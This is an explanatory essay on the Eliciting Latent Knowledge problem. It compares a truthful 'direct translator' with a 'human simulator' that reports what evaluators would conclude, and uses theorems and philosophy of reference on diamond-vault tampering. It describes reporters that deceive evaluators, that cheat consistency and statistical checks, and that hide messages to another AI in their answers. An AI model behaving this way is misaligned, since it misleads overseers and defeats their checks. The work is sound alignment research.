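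This problem disappears if reporters may state probabilities, since "one third for each box" is consistent. Answering "not here" for all three boxes also doesn't show that a reporter is a human simulator. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the AI system itself considers most probable, so a system that considered the three boxes equally likely would honestly answer "not here" each time.

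Developers can also compare answers across cases. Christiano and colleagues imagine two cases with almost the same actions and observations, where a human can see the tampering in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that case, it may be describing what humans can detect. This check can catch a human simulator that treats each case separately. But a simulator could instead look for the most believable set of answers to a whole batch of cases. The inequality still holds if a and o stand for the answers and observations of the batch.

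Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating on such checks always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. They call their argument far from conclusive, since finding a consistent set of false answers might take more computation than simply translating. The inequality determines which answers score highest, but not how hard they are to find.

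### Two theorems about evaluators

Friedl and colleagues prove related results with causal influence diagrams. These are Bayes nets whose arrows stand for causal influence, with two extra kinds of node. A decision node represents something the AI system chooses, such as its answer, and a utility node represents its reward in training. An arrow from another node into a decision node means that the system has that node's value when it chooses.

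In their main example, an AI system reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The sunshine influences the measurements in the reports, but the developers can't measure it directly, so they can't make the reward depend directly on it. The diagram therefore has no arrow from the sunshine to the reward. Similarly, the diamond's location in the vault influences the video, and people grade the answers after watching the video, but the grade doesn't depend directly on the location.

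Friedl and colleagues then add a node for the evaluator, who makes a best guess about the right answer. The AI system receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 if it doesn't. They call a system *robustly capable* on a set of conditions if it earns the highest expected reward under each of them, where a condition is a setting of the probabilities in the environment. For example, in one condition a wind gauge might be jammed so that it always shows no wind. If the reward depends on readings from another weather station, a robustly capable system will stop repeating what the jammed gauge shows.

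Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable system is a dishonest evaluation simulator. A mistake is *learnable* if, given the information the AI system has, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose the evaluator always overlooks a kind of memory access that the system can recognise as tampering. The system can then predict both that the diamond is gone and that the evaluator will say it is there.

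The proof has two steps. First, the reward goes to answers that match the evaluator's verdict, so a robustly capable system gives the verdict it expects the evaluator to reach. Second, by an earlier theorem of Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, such a system must have learned an accurate model of its environment, so its own best guess is the truth. When the evaluator is predictably wrong, the system therefore gives an answer it considers false. "Dishonest" here means that not all of the system's answers are honest. It may well be honest about everything the evaluator gets right.

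Random mistakes don't have this effect, but common human errors can. If a grader presses the wrong button at random in one case out of twenty, the true verdict is still the most probable one, and honesty is still the best strategy. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates common errors with the superstition about broken mirrors. A language model trained to predict text may answer that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, which is false but a good prediction, because texts about broken mirrors often continue that way.

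The proof of Theorem 5.1 covers almost all environments with a single decision and a single reward, under two further conditions. The best policy must depend on the probabilities in the environment, and the answer must affect nothing in the environment except the reward. The last condition fits training on recorded cases better than it fits a working vault, where the reporter's answers help decide which plan the vault carries out.

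Theorem 5.2 assumes an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but makes some under other conditions. The goals of giving the most probable true answer and matching the evaluator then lead to the same best behaviour throughout training, but to different behaviour once the evaluator is wrong. A training strategy that is indifferent between systems that are robustly capable on the training conditions may produce one that pursues the second goal. An evaluation simulator can therefore arise even when the training feedback is perfect, though the theorem doesn't establish how likely this is.

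Theorem 5.2 is essentially the argument from coincidence, applied to goals instead of candidate referents. Theorem 5.1 is closer to the argument from construction, because both use the judge's verdict as the standard, and nothing can do better than matching it. But Theorem 5.1 is about answers to single questions and doesn't cover the links between concepts that make the human simulator so hard to fault.

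### Before any question of meaning

These theorems apply even when there is no difficulty in matching words and concepts to the world. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI system and the world have the same variables. They also give each variable a unique name, and a question consists of one of these names, so "Is the diamond there?" is about the diamond by stipulation. Training can still produce a system that reports the evaluator's opinion, even though no description has to pick out the right variable.

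So even someone who had settled exactly what "diamond" refers to would still need a way to train a reporter to answer questions about that thing. The descriptive standard adds a second problem. In the theorems, the meaning of the question is fixed, but agreement on the training cases leaves open which goal the system will learn. If "diamond" refers to whatever best fits a description that people can check only on those cases, the same agreement also leaves open what the question is about.

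Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions hide a serious problem. They ask what it would mean for an AI system to answer honestly about a variable that doesn't correspond to anything in its model of the world.

Their impossibility result doesn't rule out every way of training an honest reporter. It concerns strategies that depend only on behaviour, and it counts a strategy as indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Real learning algorithms often favour some systems over others that behave identically in training, and one of these algorithms might reliably produce honest reporters. The result shows that good behaviour in training isn't enough for the developers to be certain that a reporter is honest.

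Developers could also use information other than behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods, which try to work out what a model's internal computations do. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that some such information seems necessary, since many reporters do well in training and some go wrong later. New ideas have been hard to find. The Alignment Research Center counted 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but judged in *ELK prize results* that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered.

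### Truth under some reading

Without the assumption of settled reference, the developers have to find a reading of the predictor as well as an honest reporter. A reading, which logicians call an interpretation, assigns a referent to each word. A sentence is true under an interpretation if those referents are as the sentence describes. Logicians call this *model-theoretic truth*, and it is easy to achieve because a set of sentences usually has many interpretations that make all of them true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees at least one for every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". The usual proof builds the interpretation from the expressions of the language itself, so it requires no knowledge of what the sentences are about.

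In the vault example, the sentences are the human teacher's answers, and the possible referents are quantities inside the predictor. Training selects a reading that makes the answers true, which may not be the intended one. If the quantity that tracks the diamond and one that tracks eggs vary together in training, a reading on which "diamond" refers to eggs fits the answers equally well.

More training answers eliminate many of these accidents. Suppose the predictor has a million yes-or-no quantities that have nothing to do with the diamond and behave like coin tosses. The chance that a given one matches twenty of the teacher's answers is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so on average about one will match all twenty. With forty answers, the chance that even one of the million matches them all falls to about one in a million. If the reporter can combine quantities, there are far more candidates,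 but further answers will eliminate most of those as well.

They won't eliminate a reading that follows the teacher. A reporter could predict the teacher's answer and then look for something in the predictor that makes it true. If the teacher would say "yes", the reporter uses "the diamond is there" to refer to some quantity that currently has the value yes. Each answer is then true of the predictor under the reporter's reading, even though the reporter has only copied the teacher. Requiring a single reading for all cases would exclude this trick but not h, which is itself a quantity that the reporter can calculate from the predictor's state.

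Logicians can say they mean truth under the *intended* interpretation, but logic doesn't explain what makes an interpretation the intended one. Someone translating between two human languages can get corrections from speakers of both. Here all the corrections come from the human side, and nobody can point out that one of the predictor's quantities means something else. Lewis expected this problem of multiple realisations for anyone who started from observation terms alone.

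Even the intended reading reveals only what the predictor believes, which may be false. Suppose a thief takes the diamond using a method that is new even to the predictor, so that its model still has the diamond on the pedestal. A correct translation of the model is then "the diamond is there". To answer "the diamond is gone", a reporter would have to know more about the vault than the predictor does. Finding out the truth independently would require new science as well as translation, which is a reason to aim for the predictor's beliefs even though the owner then inherits the predictor's mistakes.

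Friedl and colleagues make the same distinction between honesty and truthfulness. In one of their examples, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report that a player is offside and the referee repeats this, the referee is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for sufficiently capable systems with enough information to determine the answer. Without enough information, training can penalise a good translation even when the training answers are correct. Christiano and colleagues note that if the human operator invents a trick that also fools the predictor, training penalises the direct translator for reporting exactly what the predictor believes.

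## What happens to the fit when sensors are tampered with?

The direct translator and the human simulator fit the description of "diamond" equally well in cases that people understand. When sensors are tampered with undetectably, the clauses about appearances and observers fit the simulator better, so the description favors it over the direct translator, which is the one we want.

### A thousand cases

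Suppose there are 1,000 cases. In 600, the diamond is on its pedestal and the camera shows it. In 300, a thief has stolen it in plain view and the camera shows an empty pedestal. In the other 100, a thief has hidden the theft with a perfect fake video, so nothing looks wrong even to someone who studies the footage and the list of actions. Suppose also that the predictor is right about every case. The direct translator then answers "there" 600 times, and the human simulator answers "there" 700 times.

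We can score a clause by replacing "the diamond's being there" with a reporter's answer and counting how often the clause holds in the cases it applies to.

| Clause | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 600 of 700 | 700 of 700 |
| Expectation | 600 of 600 | 700 of 700 |
| Report | 900 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Independence | satisfied | not satisfied |

The entry clause applies to the 700 cases in which the camera shows a diamond and nothing looks wrong. Both reporters satisfy the expectation clause perfectly, because the camera shows a diamond whenever either of them answers "there". The report clause compares each answer with what observers say. The independence clause requires only that something can happen, so one example satisfies it. The translator provides 100 examples, but the simulator can't provide any, because its answer is always what observers would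 conclude.

The translator loses points only in the 100 cases with the fake video. There it scores 0 of 100 on both the entry clause and the report clause, while the simulator scores 100 of 100 on both. The developers wanted a reporter for these cases, but here the appearance clauses penalize the right answer.

Which reporter best satisfies the whole description now depends on how the developers weight the clauses. If they count the clauses that each reporter satisfies without exception, the simulator wins three to two. If they average the four percentages, scoring the independence clause as either 100 or 0, the translator wins 94 to 75. David Lewis's rule that a word names whatever comes closest to satisfying its description doesn't specify which method to use.

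The average also changes with the amount of tampering. If there are 700 thefts behind fake videos instead of 100, and the other cases stay the same, the translator's average falls to 76 and the simulator's remains at 75. With 1,000 such thefts, the translator's average is 71, which is lower than the simulator's. A planner that searches for good-looking forecasts could easily cause such an increase in tampering, but the increase wouldn't change what "diamond" refers to.

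### Adding "in normal conditions"

An obvious repair is to restrict the appearance clauses to normal conditions. People routinely make this allowance. Someone who learned the word "red" in daylight doesn't conclude that a tomato has changed colour when it looks black under a green lamp. Someone who explains "diamond" by what the camera shows presumably doesn't mean to include forged footage.

If the proviso does exclude the 100 cases with the fake video, both reporters score 600 of 600 on the entry clause, 600 of 600 on the expectation clause and 900 of 900 on the report clause in the remaining 900 cases. The simulator loses its lead, and the two are tied. Only the independence clause could still distinguish them, provided the developers don't restrict it to normal conditions as well.

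If "normal" means "looks normal", the proviso excludes nothing, because all 1,000 cases look normal. The scores are then the same as before, with the simulator ahead. Reading "normal" as "usual" doesn't help much either. With 700 successful fakes, more than half of the videos that show a diamond would be false, so a misleading video would be the usual case.

Like Carnap's test condition that nothing *is* wrong, the reading that produces a tie depends on something people can't check by looking. If they could tell which videos were fake, they could already reject every plan that involved tampering, and would need a reporter much less.

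### Chisholm's objection

Perhaps a more careful author could write appearance clauses that need no proviso. Philosophers looked for such clauses in the first half of the twentieth century. According to phenomenalism, a statement about a physical thing means the same as a collection of statements about what people would experience. The American philosopher Clarence Irving Lewis (not David Lewis) proposed a detailed theory of this kind.

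C. I. Lewis held that a statement about a physical thing is equivalent to an indefinitely large set of conditionals (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Clarence Irving Lewis*, 2007). Each has the form (S & A) → (h)E, where S is what someone seems to perceive, A is what they seem to do, E is a further experience, and (h) means "in all probability". For example, "There is a doorknob in front of me" would imply that if I seemed to see a doorknob and seemed to grasp it, I would probably seem to feel something hard and round.

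In 1948, Roderick Chisholm raised an objection that uses only a simple rule of logic. If a statement P entails T, then P together with any further statement also entails T. Let P be "There is a doorknob in front of me", let T be the conditional about feeling something hard and round, and let M be "My fingertips have been permanently anaesthetised". P and M can both be true while T is false, so P doesn't entail T. Chisholm argued that we can find a suitable M for any statement about a physical thing and any conditional about experience.

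The same argument works for the expectation clause. "The diamond is on its pedestal" doesn't entail that the camera will show a diamond, because somebody may have fed the camera a picture of an empty pedestal. The expectation clause didn't worsen the translator's fit to the 1,000 cases because none of them include tampering of that sort. The converse argument works for the entry clause, since a video of a diamond may be fake and so doesn't entail that the diamond is there.

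To restore the entailment, we would have to add that the fingers can feel or that the camera is working. These are statements about the condition of physical things, the kind of statement the theory was supposed to replace. We would also have to rule out a great many possibilities. Christiano and colleagues give an open-ended list of ways a video of healthy people could mislead. The data may not be coming from the camera, the photodetectors may fail, or the camera may be filming a moving picture, automata built to look like people, or actors trained to look happy.

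According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C. I. Lewis replied in *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948) that Chisholm had overlooked the words "in all probability". The rule about adding statements doesn't apply to probabilities, since something can be probable given P and improbable given P and M. For example, I will probably feel something hard if there is a doorknob in front of me, but I probably won't if my fingertips are also numb.

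This reply seems to suit the descriptive standard, which doesn't require strict entailment. Suppose the entry clause is only that the diamond is *probably* there if the camera shows one and nothing looks wrong. In the original example, the translator's answers satisfy this clause, since it answers "there" in 600 of 700 such cases, or about 86 per cent. The simulator's answers satisfy it too, so the two tie again. But with 700 fake videos instead of 100, the translator answers "there" in only 600 of 1,300 such cases, or 46 per cent, which doesn't satisfy even the weaker clause.

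Whether "probably" is true therefore depends on how much tampering there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects that C. I. Lewis's probabilities seem to assume normal physical conditions. W. V. Quine concluded that single statements about physical things have no consequences of their own for experience, and that only whole groups of statements do. In the vault example, the developers can hide the assumption of normal conditions inside a word like "probably", but they can't avoid it. They could drop the appearance clauses, but they would then lose the connection between "diamond" and the terms that people and the predictor share, which are those for the video and the answers.

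### When every word shifts together

Quine's conclusion might seem to help the translator. If statements are tested against experience in whole groups, the developers can use clauses that link the diamond to thieves, doors and cameras. They might add that the diamond is gone if and only if somebody has removed it. A thief removed it in 400 of the 1,000 cases, but the simulator says it is gone in only 300. This looks like a mistake that the developers can detect with the description.

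It catches the mistake only if "removed" refers to what really happened. But "removed" needs a referent in the predictor too, and the simulator has a reading for it, namely "what a human would conclude about whether somebody removed the diamond". On this reading, somebody removed the diamond in 300 cases. The number of cases in which the linking clause holds then depends on how the two readings are paired:

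| | "Removed" read as what happened | "Removed" read as what a human would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Translator's answer to "Is it gone?" | 1,000 | 900 |
| Simulator's answer to "Is it gone?" | 900 | 1,000 |

The clause "if somebody removed it, it is gone" penalises mixing the two readings, but the simulator satisfies it by reading both "removed" and "gone" in its own way. In each of the 100 cases with the fake video, a human would conclude that nobody removed the diamond and that it is still there. Both conclusions are false, but they are consistent with each other.

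The same problem affects the words in the proviso. The developers may write "nobody has tampered with the camera", or require that conditions *be* normal and not just look normal. This excludes the 100 cases if "tampered" and "normal" refer to the real state of the camera. But on the simulator's reading, "normal" means that a human would conclude that conditions are normal, which is true in all 1,000 cases, so the stricter wording excludes none of them. Adding "really" doesn't help, because its meaning also depends on what it is taken to refer to.

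Adding more linking clauses about alarms or open doors doesn't change this, because the simulator bases all its readings on one model of what a human would believe.

### Correlations and reasons

A test of the links might still expose a simulator. Christiano and colleagues describe a statistical test that uses the earlier example of repeated access to one memory location. In that example, the human simulator reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the vault has kept the diamond safe, while the direct translator reports 49% and 1%.

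If tampering and a successful defence were independent, the simulator's probabilities for each would imply about a 6% chance that both happened. But the simulator puts that chance well under 1%, because someone who has explained the video by one event no longer needs the other to explain it. The direct translator puts it at about 0.5%, which is consistent with independence given its probabilities for each event. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that give both events together a much lower probability than independence would imply.

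A more elaborate simulator might also pass this test. Christiano and colleagues sketch one that starts with the human's conclusions, looks for places where such a correlation would appear, and adjusts its answers to cancel it without changing what they imply about the observations. To do this, it has to find where human expectations about the observations are wrong. That could take a lot of computation if it has to run a huge predictor many times, but a model only twice the size of the human's might reveal the same errors with much less. The sketch is rough, so it is unclear whether the cheating would be practical. The test also requires the human to notice something unusual in the actions or the forecasts, which never happens in the 100 cases with the fake video.

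Another idea is to ask why a reporter's answers agree with each other. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. The direct translator's answers might show this link because the parts of the predictor that represent the diamond at ten and eleven minutes are strongly connected. The human simulator's answers show it because the simulator searches for explanations that humans would find consistent. In 2021 this was probably the approach that most excited Christiano and colleagues, although they couldn't say exactly what a "reason" for consistency was. A list of links isn't enough to tell the two reporters apart, because both satisfy it.

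### Fixing one word

The situation would change if the developers could fix what one word in the group refers to without relying on the others. For example, if they had a trustworthy way to find out whether somebody had removed the diamond, only the left-hand column of the table would be available. The simulator's answers about the diamond would then break the linking clause in 100 cases and the translator's in none.

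The fixed word would also help with the proviso. Suppose the description includes the clause "if the camera is working normally and somebody removes the diamond, the camera shows an empty pedestal". In the 100 cases with the fake video, somebody has removed the diamond and the camera still shows it, so the camera can't be working normally. If the entry and report clauses apply only when the camera is working normally, they no longer count against the translator in those cases, so the translator satisfies every clause and the simulator doesn't.

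Fixing "tampered" would have a weaker effect on meaning, but it might be just as useful in practice. The proviso would exclude the right 100 cases, but the appearance clauses would still end in a tie. A thief might disable a camera and then fail to open the vault, so knowing about the tampering doesn't settle whether the diamond is gone. The owner could still reject every plan that involved tampering, which may be enough to protect the vault.

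Christiano and colleagues similarly suggest that if developers could train a reporter to answer even one narrow question correctly, they might gain some leverage, because they could then require a general reporter to agree with it. The first trustworthy answer is hard to get. The words for the video and the actions already have fixed referents, but they don't help, because the human simulator uses the video and the actions too. The fixed word has to refer to something in the room that the video can misrepresent.

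### More sensors

If the owner puts a scale under the pedestal, the predictor will forecast the scale's readings, and nobody has to search the predictor's internal state to find them. This settles what "the scale's reading" refers to, but not what "the actual weight on the pedestal" refers to. Even the actual weight wouldn't show that the diamond is still there, because a thief can replace it with a piece of glass that weighs the same.

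A scale would still help. Suppose it exposes 20 of the 100 thefts behind the fake video, because those thieves forgot about the weight. A human who sees the reading now concludes that the diamond is gone, so the simulator no longer answers "there" in those 20 cases. Its "there" answers fall from 700 to 680, and its errors from 100 to 80. But it still scores better than the translator, with 680 of 680 against 600 of 680 on the entry clause and 1,000 of 1,000 against 920 on the report clause. The extra sensor reduces the number of cases in which the reporters disagree, but the simulator still scores better on the appearance clauses in the cases that remain.

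With enough sensors, this number might become very small if the thefts' methods were unrelated to the sensors. For example, if ten sensors each independently exposed a fifth of the thefts, only about 11 of the 100 would escape them all. But the vault's planner chooses actions by their forecast sensor readings. A plan that trips the scale gets a bad rating and is dropped, so only tampering that no sensor reveals survives the search.

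Christiano and colleagues still recommend setting up many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them. They dislike a contest between the owner's equipment and the vault's own AI system, and it is an empirical question whether sensors will keep working as plans become more sophisticated. Developers could instead avoid building systems that choose plans nobody understands, but somebody may have strong incentives to build such systems if they turn out to be very effective.

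## Does it help to add that appearances can deceive?

The human simulator fit most of the description well in the 1,000 cases, but it failed the independence clause completely. Anyone who has heard of glass copies or forged footage believes that a thing can look like a diamond and not be one, and someone who denied this would hardly seem to understand the word "diamond". Perhaps a belief this central should be a condition that every candidate referent has to meet, rather than one clause averaged with the others. That would exclude "what observers would conclude".

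### Being green and looking green

Sellars strongly supports this objection in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He argues that we understand "looks red" through "is red", not the reverse. Someone who glimpses an object and decides that it looks red may wonder whether it really is. They are wondering whether the object has the colour it looks to have, so "red" has the same sense in both phrases.

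His example is John, who sells neckties and has only ever looked at things in standard conditions. When John says "This is green" or "This is purple", his neighbours agree. Then he installs electric light. He offers a customer, Jim, a green tie, and Jim takes him outside, where the tie is blue. John suggests that electricity changes the colour of ties. Jim replies that ties don't change colour just because someone moves them, and that John can't have seen that the tie was green, because it wasn't. The next time somebody asks about the tie in the shop, John wants to say "green" but stops himself and says "blue", which he infers rather than sees. Eventually he learns to say that the tie looks green, but that the customer should take it outside to check.

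Sellars argues that when John learns to say that a tie looks green, he learns to withhold endorsement from the claim that it is green, rather than to report a simpler and safer kind of fact. If we say that John sees that the tie is green, we attribute the claim "this is green" to his experience and endorse it. If we say that the tie looks green to him, we attribute the same claim without endorsing it. If we say that it *merely* looks green, we reject the claim. A person must have the concepts a claim uses in order to withhold endorsement from it.

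Sellars accepts as a necessary truth that a thing is red if and only if it looks red to standard observers in standard conditions. But this is true because "standard conditions" means conditions in which things look the way they are, so the statement can't define "red".

The same order holds for diamonds. Observers conclude that the diamond is there. If "the diamond is there" meant "observers conclude that the diamond is there", then observers would be concluding that observers conclude that observers conclude, and so on without end. The human simulator's reading therefore cannot work as an account of what people mean.

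But this is an argument about how people understand words, and a reporter can calculate what a human would conclude without understanding anything. It can run a copy of the human's model and predict which sentence the person would say. The regress never starts, because the reporter only predicts the words "the diamond is there" and doesn't use them to make a claim of its own. The argument shows that the human simulator translates wrongly, but it doesn't give developers a way to detect the wrong translation when they only have cases on which both reporters agree.

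John was in a similar position before he had electric light. Everything he called green both was green and looked green to him, so his use of the word fitted either reading. Jim then showed him a tie for which the two differed, and settled its colour by carrying it into daylight. The vault's owner has no comparable way to check when the tampering is undetectable.

### One pattern out of 1,024

The independence clause says that observers can be wrong, but it doesn't say when, and the training cases contain no example.

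Suppose observers conclude that the diamond is there in ten further cases, but thieves have taken it in some of them. A candidate that matches every training answer can still answer "there" or "gone" in each case, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of answers. The clause requires at least one "gone", so it excludes only the observers' own pattern and leaves 1,023. One of those is correct, while another arbitrarily has "gone" in the third case only. With 20 cases, the clause excludes one pattern out of 1,048,576.

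Most of the remaining patterns are too arbitrary to worry about. Christiano and colleagues set aside a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it says "banana", because they expect ordinary training methods to avoid such reporters. The patterns of answers that better observers would give are more worrying, because they are systematic and there is a reason for each answer of "gone".

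### Who catches what

A reporter that simulates a careful expert says "gone" in some cases where an ordinary observer says "there". It therefore satisfies the clause "ordinary observers can be fooled", although it is still a simulator. The earlier sequence of improved training answers provides several such reporters, and each catches some errors and makes others:

| Whose conclusion the reporter gives | Tampering it catches | Tampering it misses |
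|---|---|---|
| An observer at the screen | Whatever looks suspicious to that person | Any trick the person didn't think of |
| The operator who planned the tampering | The operator's own trick | Tricks that the operator didn't plan |
| A human who makes the best inferences possible in the human model | Tricks that use only ideas humans already have | Tricks based on facts missing from that model |
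| Humans with AI assistants | Tricks based on science they could reach within the computing budget | Tricks based on what only the predictor has learned |

The operator's advantage over the observer can be very large. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an operator who writes some text and encrypts it, where an equally clever observer might need exponentially long to work out the text. But the operator has this advantage only because he made the plan. When the vault's AI system chooses the actions, a reporter that simulates the operator has to predict what a person who had chosen those actions would say about them. If the attack depends on physics unknown to humans, that person could only have chosen it by chance, and would be as surprised as the observer. Such an action may also have stranger explanations, for example that somebody has killed the operator and a more intelligent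 AI system now makes the decisions.

The third reporter no longer depends on who had the idea, but it still fails on the attack through transistors. AI assistants could teach people the physics behind that attack, and the fourth reporter would then catch it. The remaining problem is knowledge that takes too many resources to explain. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, with a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The model that explains could plausibly cost much more to train.

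So the errors become rarer at each step but harder to find, and the last row may still contain some. The Alignment Research Center says that by "human simulator" it really means a simulator of the limit of this process, in which AI helps humans train another AI that helps humans, and so on. It concedes that such a simulator might be too slow or complex for training to find, or might answer every question correctly, but nobody has shown either.

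Some entrants in the center's contest hoped to reach the truth by extrapolation. Let H(1), H(2), … be a series of judges, each more careful than the one before, whose verdicts eventually become correct. Developers can collect answers from H(1) to H(N) and hope that the reporter extrapolates to the correct verdicts. But the reporter might instead learn to answer as a later judge H(M) would, and if H(M) overlooks some kinds of tampering, the reporter will too.

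Developers could instead label every answer with the number of the judge who gave it, so that the reporter has to learn how verdicts change as judges improve, including the mistakes of the early ones. They would then ask for the verdict of judge one million. But no such judge supplied a training answer. If the reporter has learned how the training answers were produced, it might treat the number as an error, as a clerk would treat an age of 900 on a form.

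### Unlimited inspection

It might seem better to skip the intermediate judges and define the diamond's presence by an ideal one:

- The diamond is there if and only if someone who inspected the vault without limit would conclude that it is there.

This is a counterfactual conditional, which states what would happen if something else happened. It avoids the problem with Carnap's burnt match, which would not have dissolved if someone had put it in water. Many philosophers long thought they could define solubility and similar dispositions this way.

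C. B. Martin's paper *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994) contains the best-known objection. *Minkish dispositions* retells his example of a dead wire connected to a machine called an electro-fink. The machine detects when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the wire passes the conditional test for being live, even though it is dead whenever nothing is touching it. Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, describes the reverse arrangement, in which the wire is live but the conditional is false because the machine stops the power.

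A thief can do the same with a diamond. Suppose he keeps it in his pack and waits next door with an alarm that goes off when an inspection begins. He returns the diamond before the inspector looks and takes it away again afterwards. Anyone who inspected the vault, however long they stayed, would conclude that the diamond is there, even though it is in his pack now, while nobody is inspecting.

This differs from the earlier kinds of tampering because the ideal observer makes no mistake. The diamond would be on its pedestal during the inspection. More care, better instruments and unlimited time don't help, since the inspection changes the answer to the owner's question. Conversely, if the vault drops the diamond into a shaft whenever somebody enters, every inspector would correctly find the pedestal empty, although the diamond is on it now.

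The problem arises even without a thief. *dispositions and counterfactual* (2006), a philosophy blog post, discusses it as the "conditional fallacy", a name that comes from Robert Shope. My ideal self would believe "I am ideal", but it doesn't follow that I ought to believe it. Similarly, suppose the owner asks whether anyone has been in the vault today. An inspector who went in to check would have to conclude that someone has, so the conditional gives the wrong answer every day that nobody goes in.

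In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis agreed with Martin that the simple conditional fails, since a test can give a thing the disposition it tests for. His repair, roughly, is to require the thing to keep, throughout the test, the property its disposition depends on. According to *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, most philosophers now think the simple version is false, and Lewis's repair solves the problem of finkish cases such as this.

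For the vault, the repaired conditional would be about an inspection during which the diamond stays wherever it is now. This rules out the counterexample in which the thief brings the diamond back. But the condition now refers to the diamond's location, which is what the developers wanted to define. They could apply it to the predictor only after identifying the diamond within the predictor.

Philosophers also discuss *masked* dispositions, where the thing keeps its property but something prevents the usual effect. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone dropped it. A thief who drugs the inspector creates a mask, because the diamond is gone throughout the inspection but the inspector concludes that it is there. The developers could add that nobody drugs the inspector, but then they would be listing normal conditions again.

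### Reporting theft often enough

People believe that hidden theft is possible, and they also have a rough idea of how common it is. The independence clause therefore has a statistical version, in which a good reporter should report hidden theft about as often as humans expect it.

Suppose the owner thinks that 2% of the videos that look fine conceal a theft. Among 5,000 such videos, the owner expects about 100 hidden thefts. A human simulator that always gives the most believable answer reports none, because "the diamond is there" is the better guess for each video. The developers can notice this discrepancy without knowing which videos are misleading.

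Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest similarly suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, even when the video stays the same. They considered two worlds with the same video, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which somebody has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds, but the direct translator doesn't.

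The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed, a number from which a program derives choices that look random. The reporter would use the seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the observations, choosing each world with the probability that the human would assign to it after seeing those observations. This is called sampling from the human's posterior distribution.

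If 100 of the 5,000 videos do conceal a theft, and the predictor is right about all of them, the three reporters give these results on average:

| Reporter | Says "stolen" when the diamond is there (4,900 cases) | Says "stolen" when it is stolen (100 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator, best guess | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human simulator, sampling | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Direct translator | 0 | 100 | 100 |

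The sampling reporter makes 196 mistakes, almost twice as many as the reporter that gives its best guess. Yet it passes the statistical test and satisfies the independence clause, because it sometimes answers "gone" when every observer says "there". In training cases where people have no real doubt, it has almost no alternatives to sample from, so it gives nearly the same answers as the other reporters. It also samples a whole world at once, so its answers about the thief, the door and the camera are consistent.

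More detailed statistics don't necessarily expose it. Let P(w) be the probability that the human gives to a world w before seeing anything, and P(w | o) the probability after observations o. Let p(o) be how often o actually occurs. The sampling reporter then describes world w with the frequency

- q(w) = Σ p(o) × P(w | o),

where the sum runs over all possible observations. If observations occur as often as the human expects, this sum is equal to P(w). The reporter's answers then have exactly the frequencies that the human expects, for hidden theft and for every combination of events. The direct translator has them only if the human's expectations are correct. If thieves have actually taken the diamond in 5% of the cases that look fine, the translator correctly reports 250 hidden thefts, and the statistical test counts against it.

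Another group of proposals would reward a reporter only if its answers help a second AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. It is hard to work backwards from a seed, so random answers would be of little use. But the reporter could hide messages to the second system in the wording of its answers, or in its answers to questions people are unsure about. Developers might respond by allowing only a few fixed answers and requiring them to be consistent. Even then, the Alignment Research Center thinks a reporter could sometimes encode information in details that the observations leave open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The center counted this as a substantial extra assumption, because such encoding may be too hard to compute, and it awarded prizes to proposals that only this objection defeated.

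Developers can avoid asking about the moon, but they have to ask about tampering. Once people accept that tampering may leave no trace, they can't tell from the observations whether it has happened, so the reporter can use its answer about tampering for its message too. The independence clause makes this easier because it allows the answer "gone" for any video, however good it looks.

### Comparing many cases

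If a reporter samples separately in each case, developers may still be able to detect it by comparing its answers across cases. Suppose they take 100 plans and run each through the predictor on ten evenings so alike that a hidden theft would succeed on all ten or on none. The translator then gives ten matching answers for each plan. A reporter that says "stolen" at random 2% of the time gives ten matching answers for only about 82 of the plans, since 0.98¹⁰ is about 0.82. For the other 18 or so, it says the theft happened on some evenings but not on others.

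The Alignment Research Center awarded a prize to a proposal by Sam Marks that compares cases in a similar way. A thief puts up a screen showing a film of the undisturbed room. Putting it up takes one second in the first attempt, half a second in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on, until in the tenth the screen goes up between two frames of the camera's video. The direct translator's answers hardly change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, while the human simulator's answer is "gone" for the first nine attempts and "there" for the tenth. Developers could penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only a little.

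It is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the developers compare the predictor's internal states, they assume that similar states describe similar worlds. But a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, and inserting the word "not" would then change the state only slightly while making it describe a very different world. The direct translator would have to change its answers abruptly and would be penalized for doing so.

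Christiano and colleagues propose a more general penalty than the one based on comparing two similar cases. Developers ask the reporter the same question about many inputs, and a person judges how plausible the overall distribution of answers is.

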